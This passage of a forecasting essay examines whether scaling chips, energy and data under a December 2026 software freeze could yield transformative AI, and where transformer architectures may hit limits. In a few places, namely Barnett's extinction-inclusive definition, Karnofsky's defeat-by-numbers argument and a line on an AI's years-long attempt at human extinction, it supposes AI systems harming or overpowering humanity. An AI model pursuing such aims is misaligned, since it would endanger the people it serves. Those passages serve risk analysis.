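| 21,000 tokens | 10^31 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 222,000 tokens | 8 × 10^36 | 7 × 10^39 |

The second row uses the length of an average scientific paper. The first and last rows use the ends of the range that Epoch's researchers considered 80% likely to contain the length that matters, and the third uses the middle of that range. The resulting compute estimates range from less than a current training run uses to more than a trillion times that amount. Epoch's model also used wide ranges for the slowdown and the scaling exponents. Epoch calls these inputs "illustrative and highly speculative" and took several of them from a poll of its staff.

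Epoch describes the result as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating human text. The bound is also soft because the scaling law was fitted to general internet text, while scientific writing may be harder to imitate, and because it depends on the irreducible loss, estimates of which vary considerably with the choice of formula. If human text is more predictable than the Chinchilla formula implies, a perfect judge could distinguish the models' text from human text much sooner than these figures suggest.

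A deeper problem with the premise about competence is that a human judge who reads a paper usually can't repeat the experiment. A model could pass by writing a paper in perfect style with invented results, without being able to make a discovery. A perfect judge would know what the experiment really shows, so a model would need to know it too to fool that judge. The slowdown factor is supposed to account for the difference between these two judges, but it accounts only for humans being slower, and people may never detect some errors however much they read. The compute required could therefore be higher than the supposed upper bound.

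In Epoch's compute-based framework, which Barnett set out in 2023, the direct approach implies that fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2022 methods. Barnett then lowered his own estimate to about 10^32 with 2023 methods, because the direct approach gives an upper bound and he wanted a best guess. Epoch's published model makes a similar correction by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 by five sevenths, which turns 10^35 into roughly 10^32. Barnett gave his estimate a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of his probability lay between 10^29 and 10^35.

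One early reader thought the direct approach's distribution, which seemed to peak at about 10^35, was much too high. He thought imitating people was a very inefficient way to build a powerful system, and he expected something like 10^29 to be enough, about as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. But much of this argument depends on developers switching to better training methods, and under a freeze they could use only those already in the recipe. The recipe of December 2026 does include large-scale reinforcement learning, which neither Barnett's calculation nor the Chinchilla formula covers.

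Barnett's definition of transformative AI comes closer to extinction than Cotra's. It counts any year in which the world economy or its energy use reaches 30% above the previous peak, and also any year in which fewer than a billion people remain alive. A billion is still 250,000 times the few thousand survivors from whom the RAND team thought humanity could recover. Another reader objected that the forecast seemed to treat training a capable AI as certain to cause one of these outcomes, a step that needs its own argument. Barnett agreed that he had neglected it. At most, the direct approach would produce a system that works like a human expert. Karnofsky's argument about defeat by numbers requires such a system, but his other premises would still need defending.

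### Can a brain tell us what a transformer needs?

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain, or in the history of evolution, is a poor guide to how much a particular algorithm needs, because the algorithm may use its computation very differently. Similarly, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would infer that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

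Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did, although people often take this argument as a reason to expect it later. Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Yudkowsky had once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky thought that researchers would find a better paradigm long before anyone could afford the large runs in Cotra's forecast. In 2026, Alexander concluded that no such paradigm had appeared, and that progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky's date was still closer, because the existing paradigm produced results sooner than she expected.

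Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AI early doesn't apply if software is frozen, but his doubt about the anchors still does. If we can learn little from the brain about how much compute a transformer needs, today's methods might produce transformative AI at 10^28 FLOP, or they might still fall short at 10^41. Cotra's wide range covers much of this uncertainty. She also used the brain only to estimate the size of the model, and based the amount of training on experiments with real networks.

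Kokotajlo defends such comparisons with an example from aviation. He guessed that aeroplanes became possible at about the time engines matched bird muscles in power-to-weight ratio, then looked it up and found that the Wright brothers' engine was close. A critic replied that this was a prediction about the past and was off by a factor of ten. An error that size would be excellent for a forecast that spans more than a dozen factors of ten, but one successful case, chosen with hindsight, can't show how often the method works.

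Today's models offer a more direct test. Cotra estimated that a mouse has about 10^12 synapses, and she expected networks well below that size to be less capable than mice. The largest language models now have about as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, and they write software and prove theorems. Yet a mouse learns its way around an unfamiliar place from far less experience than any of these models needed in training. Comparing sizes alone would not have predicted either result. Such comparisons seem a little better for predicting when an artificial network will become useful for something than for predicting what it will be useful for.

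## Could the chips, energy and data be found?

Developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, some 400 times the largest known run. Barnett thought 10^32 FLOP would be enough with 2023's methods, but a run that size would have cost about a year of world economic output at 2024 prices. Cotra's figure of 10^35 FLOP is out of reach without far better chips. With the software frozen, though, developers would probably run short of human-written text before they ran short of chips or energy.

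### Chips and money

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia processor that can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because installation takes months. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably had more than a million. These two companies, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power.

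The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, as *Epoch AI* reports. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a similar figure, 2.6-fold, for one year's growth in total capacity. At that rate the world should now have about 50 million H100-equivalents. If all of them spent a year on one training run, at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform

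(5 × 10^7) × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP

All the AI chips on Earth today would need about 80 years to reach 10^32 FLOP and 80,000 years to reach 10^35. If the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a single year of computing would be enough for 10^32 FLOP in about five years and for 10^35 in about twelve.

The main obstacle is money. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power requires spending to nearly double every year. After seven years, spending would equal the world's entire output, and the world's chips could do about 8 × 10^32 FLOP a year. If spending levelled off at a tenth of world output, computing power would eventually grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, and it would take about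 thirty more years to reach 10^35 FLOP a year.

The leading companies can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, which Epoch thinks feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. An AI that could do this would already be transformative, or close to it, so with software frozen, hardware scaling would have to get most of the way to transformative AI on budgets not yet raised by AI-driven growth.

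There are already signs of strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Another increase as large as the one since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years instead of about six.

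### How large one run could be by 2030

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to *Epoch AI*. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 data centre to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips the following month. Running for three months at 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 14 times as much. But companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users, and Epoch AI has estimated that training accounts for only about a third of the electricity AI uses.

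The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site on Epoch's list of future projects, Meta's Hyperion, would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips in January 2028. That would be a doubling every ten months, although companies may not have announced all their plans.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is still the most detailed study of the next few years. It separately estimated the largest training run each constraint would allow, for runs lasting two to nine months.

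| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at linked sites across the United States | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

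The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible and that power would probably be the first limit reached. The run would need about 6 gigawatts, around 200 times the power used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, for about 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected power to grow less than computation because chips would be more efficient, arithmetic would be 8-bit and runs would last longer.

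The supply of chips has kept pace so far. The study's central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents available for one run. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029, and an eighth of that would be enough for the run. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* still projected that the trends in compute, investment, data and energy would continue, and listed chip and energy supplies, investor sentiment and regulation among the most likely causes of a slowdown. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes another Epoch projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts.

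A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 2,000 times larger than one of 10^26. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the larger run would remove about three quarters of the reducible loss that remains at 10^26, if there were enough fresh text. It would still use 1/500 of the compute that Barnett estimates transformative AI requires.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how much this limits the size of the run. Engineers can divide the work by giving chips different text, different layers or different pieces of the same layer. The more finely they divide it, the more time the chips spend exchanging results. With H100s and ordinary networks, efficiency in a three-month run starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A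 developer can exceed this by buying more chips and accepting that they will sit idle more of the time.

Delays set a harder limit, because some steps must happen in order. A layer cannot start until the layer before it has finished, and the training code has to adjust the weights after one batch of text before it moves on to the next. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified transformer, each of L layers performs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and takes at least as long as two more on the way back. If each takes at least t seconds, including the time to pass on the result, then

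time for one adjustment ≥ 4 × L × t

number of adjustments = D / b = 20N / b

total training time ≥ 80 × N × L × t / b

where b is the number of tokens in a batch and the developer uses 20 tokens per parameter. They took 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds. In three months, the largest model that could finish training would then have about 4 × 10^14 parameters, and training it would take 6ND, or 120N², which is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. This is just enough for the brain-sized transformer in Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Beyond that, no number of extra chips helps.

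The limit grows with the square of the training time, so a run of 10^35 FLOP would take about 16 years if nothing else changed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think anything like today's technology could cut the delay about tenfold at most. That would raise the three-month limit a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP.

Larger batches would help more, because the code would adjust the weights fewer times. But past a certain size, extra text in a batch barely improves the estimate of which way to move the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest useful batch grows as the sixth root of training compute. Measurements by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest something closer to the cube root, in which case the absolute limit could be as high as 3 × 10^36 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this faster growth rather optimistic. It would not require a new idea, though, because the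 largest useful batch is a property of the frozen recipe, and nobody has yet measured it at such scales.

These estimates are rough and ignore broken chips. They also apply only to a single training run. Separate copies of a finished model have little need to exchange data, so an operator could keep adding copies long after training a larger model had become impossible.

Cost would probably stop a developer first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that at 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. At the same price per operation, 10^35 FLOP would cost roughly a thousand years of world output.

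### The energy for 10^35 operations

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at 2 × 10^15 operations a second it performs about 3 × 10^12 operations per joule. A run of 10^35 FLOP would therefore take

10^35 / (3 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^22 joules

The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules of energy a year in all forms, so this is more than fifty years' worth. That is an underestimate, because a data centre needs about 1,700 watts for each H100 once networking, cooling and other equipment are included, and the chips rarely approach their theoretical speed. At that power and 40% of the theoretical speed, the run would use about 350 years' worth of the world's energy.

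Better chips change this result more than anything else could. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of ordinary silicon chips, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. A chip loses energy when its transistors switch, when it charges the wires between them, and through leakage. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, reliable switching needs perhaps ten to a hundred times that, and a single operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The wires are a further obstacle, because the charge needed per centimetre has barely fallen in one or two decades.

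| Efficiency (operations per joule) | World energy use needed for 10^32 FLOP | World energy use needed for 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^11 (H100s in a working data centre) | 4 months | 350 years |
| 3 × 10^12 (H100 at full speed, chip alone) | 20 days | 55 years |
| 6 × 10^14 (200 times better, 8-bit numbers) | 2.4 hours | 100 days |
| 4.7 × 10^15 (silicon ceiling, 4-bit numbers) | 19 minutes | 13 days |

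Thirteen days of world energy use still equals about 17 months of US electricity generation. But a determined group of governments could conceivably supply that much over several years, whereas they could not supply the amounts in the first two rows.

The last row also assumes 4-bit arithmetic. If the frozen recipe trains with 8-bit numbers, switching to 4-bit changes the calculation and may require new methods to keep training stable, so a strict freeze would stop at the row above. Progress towards the ceiling is also slow. Epoch AI found that chips used for AI had become about 28% more efficient each year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take a little over 21 years.

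A trillionfold increase from today's 10^26 FLOP, to 10^38, would use about 35 years of the world's energy even at the 4-bit efficiency ceiling. Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase started from about 10^23 FLOP and ended at 10^35. Reaching 10^38 would require a different kind of computer, such as the reversible designs that Ho and colleagues left out of their analysis, which in principle can avoid most of the energy loss.

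### When the text runs out

At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text fixes the amount of compute that a developer can use well:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web has about 500 trillion words of unique text, but much of it is poor quality. A common estimate of the usable stock is 300 trillion tokens.

| Tokens | Compute they support (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 (usable human text, read once) | 3 × 10^28 |
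| 1.2 × 10^15 (the same text, if four readings were as good as fresh text) | 4 × 10^29 |
| 2 × 10^16 (the upper end of Epoch's range for 2030, with images, video and repetition) | 10^32 |
| 6 × 10^17 | 10^35 |

The usable text thus runs out at about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and a run of 10^35 FLOP would need almost 2,000 times as much text. The web grows by only about 3% a year, so waiting for people to write more would not help. A developer who used 500 tokens per parameter, at the low end of Microsoft AI's practice, would run out of text at about 10^27 FLOP.

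A developer could still make the model bigger without adding text. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained once on all 3 × 10^14 tokens would have 0.011 nats of reducible loss left, compared with 0.063 for the best model at 10^26 FLOP. With unlimited fresh text, a run of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP would reach the same loss as the infinitely large model. If the formula is right, models could still improve considerably with the available text, but no amount of hardware would let them match a 10^32 FLOP run with unlimited fresh text.

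### What repetition achieves

The obvious response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text for up to about four passes was nearly as good as using fresh text, but that each further pass helped less. Under their formula, more repetition would never make a model worse.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that more compute eventually made models worse when the training recipe and the supply of text stayed fixed. This is the closest experiment to scaling hardware alone with a limited supply of text. They had 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they could use. With ordinary settings, loss fell at first but rose again after too many passes through the text, because the model was memorising it. Loss also fell and then rose as they made the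 model bigger. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Two simple changes fixed the problem. The first was much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling the weights towards zero during training. The best value for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary model. The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions. With both changes and unlimited compute, the estimated limit was 3.17 nats. The ordinary recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. The best set of models actually trained, five with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the ordinary recipe would have with 3.75 times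 as much text.

The gain stayed at about fivefold in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues expect it to persist with more data. The whole stock of human text is nearly 200,000 times the size of their largest test. If the gain held at that scale, the stock would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^15 tokens. A training run of 10^35 FLOP would need more than 350 times as many.

Newer work has added a smaller gain. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained each model on both the original passages and a second version of each with random words hidden. With 100 million tokens of text, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model that already used strong weight decay from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

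Xu and colleagues also found in their experiments that a shortage of text hurt larger models more, which the Chinchilla formula does not allow for. The figure of 0.011 nats for an infinitely large model is therefore probably too optimistic, perhaps by a wide margin.

These three remedies count as software progress, so a freeze would rule them out unless laboratories were already using them in December 2026. Averaging several models and hiding words are changes of method. Stronger weight decay only changes a number in a settings file, but if the existing rule for choosing that number doesn't allow for heavy repetition, someone has to discover a better rule.

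Synthetic data, text written by models for training other models, is the most important case because it has no fixed supply. Generating it also takes fairly little compute, about a third as many operations per token as training a model of the same size on it. The new model can surpass the one that wrote its text. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text from another model of the same size, the new model did about as well as their estimated limit for an infinitely large model trained on the real text alone.

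Under a freeze, laboratories could use more hardware to produce more synthetic data, but they could not change which texts their models rewrite, which problems they pose or how they filter out errors. A training run of 10^35 FLOP would require today's procedures to produce nearly 2,000 useful tokens for every token people have written.

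## Does the transformer design set a ceiling of its own?

A transformer can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before it produces each token. That limit largely disappears once the model can write out its working, so it is not a ceiling on what a scaled-up system could eventually compute. Critics also argue that large language models can't keep learning after training, need far too much data and never produce a really new idea. These claims are harder to test, and in 2026 strong contrary evidence emerged only for the one about new ideas.

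### A fixed number of steps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, each hiding a different object, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. A person can work out where every object ends up by remembering the current arrangement and updating it after each swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand updates, one after another. Following something that keeps changing is called state tracking, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a language model, gives this shell game as an example of the hardest kind. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) finds the same problem in following a chess game from a list of moves and in working out what a Python program will do.

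A transformer processes the whole list at once, layer by layer, and then answers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so if the model had to work out each arrangement from the previous one, every swap would need a deeper layer, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates. A model with 80 layers would then run out of layers after about 80 swaps.

A transformer can shorten the work by combining swaps in pairs, since two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement and it can combine many pairs at the same time. Eight swaps become four rearrangements in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. A list of n swaps takes about log₂ n rounds, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed.

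In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed that a cleverer shortcut probably doesn't exist. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple switches that each compare the number of their inputs that are on with a threshold. They proved that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce anything the transformer does in one pass. The number of switches in the circuit grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, and most computer scientists believe that the shell game with five objects lies outside it. If they are right, no choice of weights would let a transformer with a fixed number of layers play the game in one pass for lists of every length.

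That belief is unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The theorem also concerns exact answers on very long inputs, so a transformer may handle short lists easily. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as easy to scale up as the transformer may have a similar weakness, because doing so much work in parallel both limits transformers and makes them practical to train at a huge scale.

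Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how long a list a given transformer can handle. They proved that one with d layers can do this kind of tracking on inputs of up to

n = 2^((d − 9)/4) + 1

tokens. That is 54 tokens for a model with 32 layers and about 220,000 for one with 80, because every four extra layers double the length. They then trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects and found that doubling the length took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the theory. Making the layers wider helped far less, since doubling the width added only about seven tokens. By their fitted lines, a model with 24 layers and a width of 512 can handle about 310 tokens. A model with six layers would need a width of roughly 700 trillion to match it.

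Hardware scaling can therefore push this limit back, as long as larger models also get deeper. In Microsoft AI's series of models, width grows in proportion to the number of layers, so a thousand times as many parameters means roughly ten times as many layers. A model with 780 layers instead of 78 could in principle track lists far longer than anyone could write, but the extra layers would slow training. Some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, probably need more sequential steps than even this depth provides.

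### Writing the steps down

A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for every token. In the shell game, it can write down the arrangement after the first swap, read it back, and write down the arrangement after the second. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that T written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers compute anything a circuit with T switches can. In their proof, the model works through the circuit one switch at a time. An attention layer fetches the switch's inputs, a feed-forward layer works out its output, and the model writes that output as the next token.

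Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on rearrangements of five objects. In most cases, models that had to answer directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement solved the task, even with few layers. The models that wrote out their steps might have done better because their training contained more information, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back. These models did much worse, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra sequential steps.

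How much writing helps depends on how many steps the model may take. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that writing helps little if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can play the shell game. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with unlimited steps can carry out any computation.

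Today's reasoning models therefore have no known ceiling on the kinds of problem they could solve in principle, but they may need a lot of time. Even with one token per swap, a copy that writes 10 tokens a second would take more than a day to work through a million swaps. Running more copies at once would not shorten this, because each step has to wait for the one before.

### Can a model learn what it could represent?

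Like the approximation theorems that Kokotajlo relied on, these results don't guarantee that training would find the right weights. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* reports that transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn the shell game, while a simple recurrent network, which carries a memory from each token to the next, learned it with one layer. But *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that language models trained specifically on sequences of swaps did learn to track them. Some learned the pairwise shortcut. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used the shortcut to find the right one.

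Results on more realistic material are less encouraging. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the shell game into program code that occasionally prints the values of its variables. Transformers still failed to learn the task, while some recurrent networks succeeded.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that gets a reward only for a correct final answer. The model learns to reason step by step if its training includes enough easy problems that take few steps. Without them, the training time grows exponentially with the length of the problems. Extra hardware does little to offset exponential growth. Adding easy problems would avoid it with little extra compute, but under a software freeze developers couldn't change how they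 choose the problems.

The best recent models still have trouble tracking some kinds of changes through long lists. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well when a list only gave variables new values. When variables swapped values, or each new value depended on the old one, accuracy fell to the level of guessing as the lists reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The paper also analyses a collection of Python functions and concludes that ordinary code often involves this harder kind of tracking.

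A better architecture did not solve the problem by itself. The same researchers tested hybrids, which combine attention with layers that carry a running memory. Small hybrids trained directly on swaps learned to handle lists of the lengths they trained on, which transformers of the same size did not fully manage. But pretraining on general text had not taught a 7-billion-parameter hybrid to solve swaps, though its design could represent the solution. It did no better than guessing, even on short lists.

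The theorems also assume that the model never makes a mistake. If a model writes out 64,000 swaps and gets each one right 99.99% of the time, it has a 0.17% chance of getting them all right. At 99.999%, the chance is 53%, so here too a small gain in reliability could make a large difference. A model that can run programs could avoid the problem by writing a few lines of code to track the swaps. Code helps less when nobody has listed the changes, for example when an AI has to keep track of what each person in an organisation knows or suspects.

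### Learning on the job

People usually get much better at a job over their first year. Large language models don't improve with experience in this way, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it.

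A model can learn from its context, the text it is currently working with, but it loses what it learned there when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to a form of amnesia. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context limit. A copy of the model producing 10 tokens a second would fill that in about seven hours, and more than 1,200 times in a year. An attempt to cause human extinction could take years and would depend on learning from setbacks.

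Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that training a model to imitate people can't teach it to learn continually. To imitate someone who spends years mastering a new field, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce that person's learning within its own calculations. Byrnes thinks this is far beyond what such a model can do, however long its context. A developer could write a program that keeps collecting new data and retraining the weights, but Byrnes says in a comment on the post that the learning would then come from that program. Under a software freeze, laboratories could use such a program only if it was already part of their methods. Byrnes warns against concluding from this that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

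Ordinary notes may be good enough as memory for many purposes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that models can write notes and read them back later, and newer models do this better. For example, Kimi K2.5 tends to treat any note at the start of its context as important, so it keeps bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, which Claude ignores. If models get better at judging which notes matter as they get larger, more hardware alone would make their memory more useful.

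A model's notes probably work better for facts than for skills. In the 1970s, researchers built medical programs by asking doctors for their rules, and these programs lacked any expertise that the doctors couldn't put into words. Notes are likely to have the same weakness. Retraining avoids it, and a laboratory with a frozen training recipe could still retrain its models on records of their work, more often if it had more hardware. If the weights were frozen, the models would have only their notes.

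Some people at Anthropic expected a better solution soon. *Teaching AI to learn*, in the newsletter Transformer, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and that researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. A 2026 article in the same newsletter, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, still described language models' weights as frozen after training.

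The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models' limited use outside coding shows that they lack important abilities. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he rejects the usual explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology. His evidence is now a year old, and models have improved a lot since. But his view fits METR's finding in November 2026 that models' judgement still lagged behind their performance on checkable tasks.

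### Experience and perception

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. He thinks an intelligent system should learn how the world works from sight and sound as well as words, predict the important features of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, and learn from the results of its own actions. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a Meta model based on this approach, learned to move objects it had not seen before.

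It is less clear whether a language model can build its own picture of the world from text. The newsletter's article describes an early GPT-style model that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet represented the whole board internally. Another transformer learned to give almost perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map was full of impossible routes. Test scores can therefore be misleading, because a model with a bad map can do well until it has to leave the usual roads.

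People also seem to learn from much less experience than AI systems do. One person learned to drive in Florida with 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, since a learner driver has already spent more than 15 years seeing and moving around. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests that people may not be better learners in general. Evolution may have prepared us for tasks that matter in human life, and that preparation would be little help in predicting how a protein folds.

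More hardware can make up for inefficient learning when a simulator or automatic checker can provide more practice. It helps less with rare events or plans that nobody can rehearse. A larger model might also get better at learning from a few examples in its context. Models acquire this ability during training, but it need not be as inefficient as the training itself.

Visual perception is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues (2026), contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. That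 would make sense if the model misses a detail when it first processes the picture, because later reasoning can't restore it. But a weakness that shows up in a few percent of answers is poor evidence for a ceiling at every size, and the exam did not test how a larger model trained in the same way would do.

### New ideas

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has holes. Cao thinks people invent things by changing the concepts they think with, whereas a trained model can only recombine what it has stored. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines language models with programs that manipulate explicit concepts. In an early demonstration, its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. The demonstration was not strong evidence for his view, because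 the article's author and editor got a similar design from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing such designs for decades.

Mathematics provides a better test, and the results are evidence against Cao's view. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem states that no formula-like procedure can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* had listed computing the permanent among the tasks that a transformer probably can't do in one pass. Models have now proved a theorem about a quantity that they probably can't calculate in one pass for large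 tables, so a limit on single passes is weak evidence of a limit on what a system can discover. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture is also evidence against Cao's view.

Cao could reply that he meant language models on their own, and that a separate program could check the proof of VP ≠ VNP. But a checker can only help reject a bad proof, not supply the idea for a good one. He could more reasonably say that proving a stated conjecture is different from inventing the concepts that make a new field possible. Every attempt in mathematics can also be clearly judged right or wrong, which is true of few other fields.

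These results can't show that size alone overcame an earlier ceiling. Between 2022 and 2026, laboratories bought more chips but also improved their data, reinforcement learning and tools. They may also have changed the architecture, which outsiders can't rule out because many details of the best models are secret. Nobody has trained a vastly larger model with the methods of 2022 for comparison. A freeze that starts in December 2026 would keep all these improvements, so any ceiling must be higher than what today's models can do, but the proofs don't show how much higher.

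### Would a new paradigm arrive anyway?

Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, this time with very big computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. A company would look for a better design even if the old one had no ceiling, so none of this proves that scaling has stopped working.

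Scott Alexander thinks a ceiling would give people little reason to relax. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive by using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far. If the last breakthrough of a given size came a years ago, then

chance of another within t years = t/(a + t)

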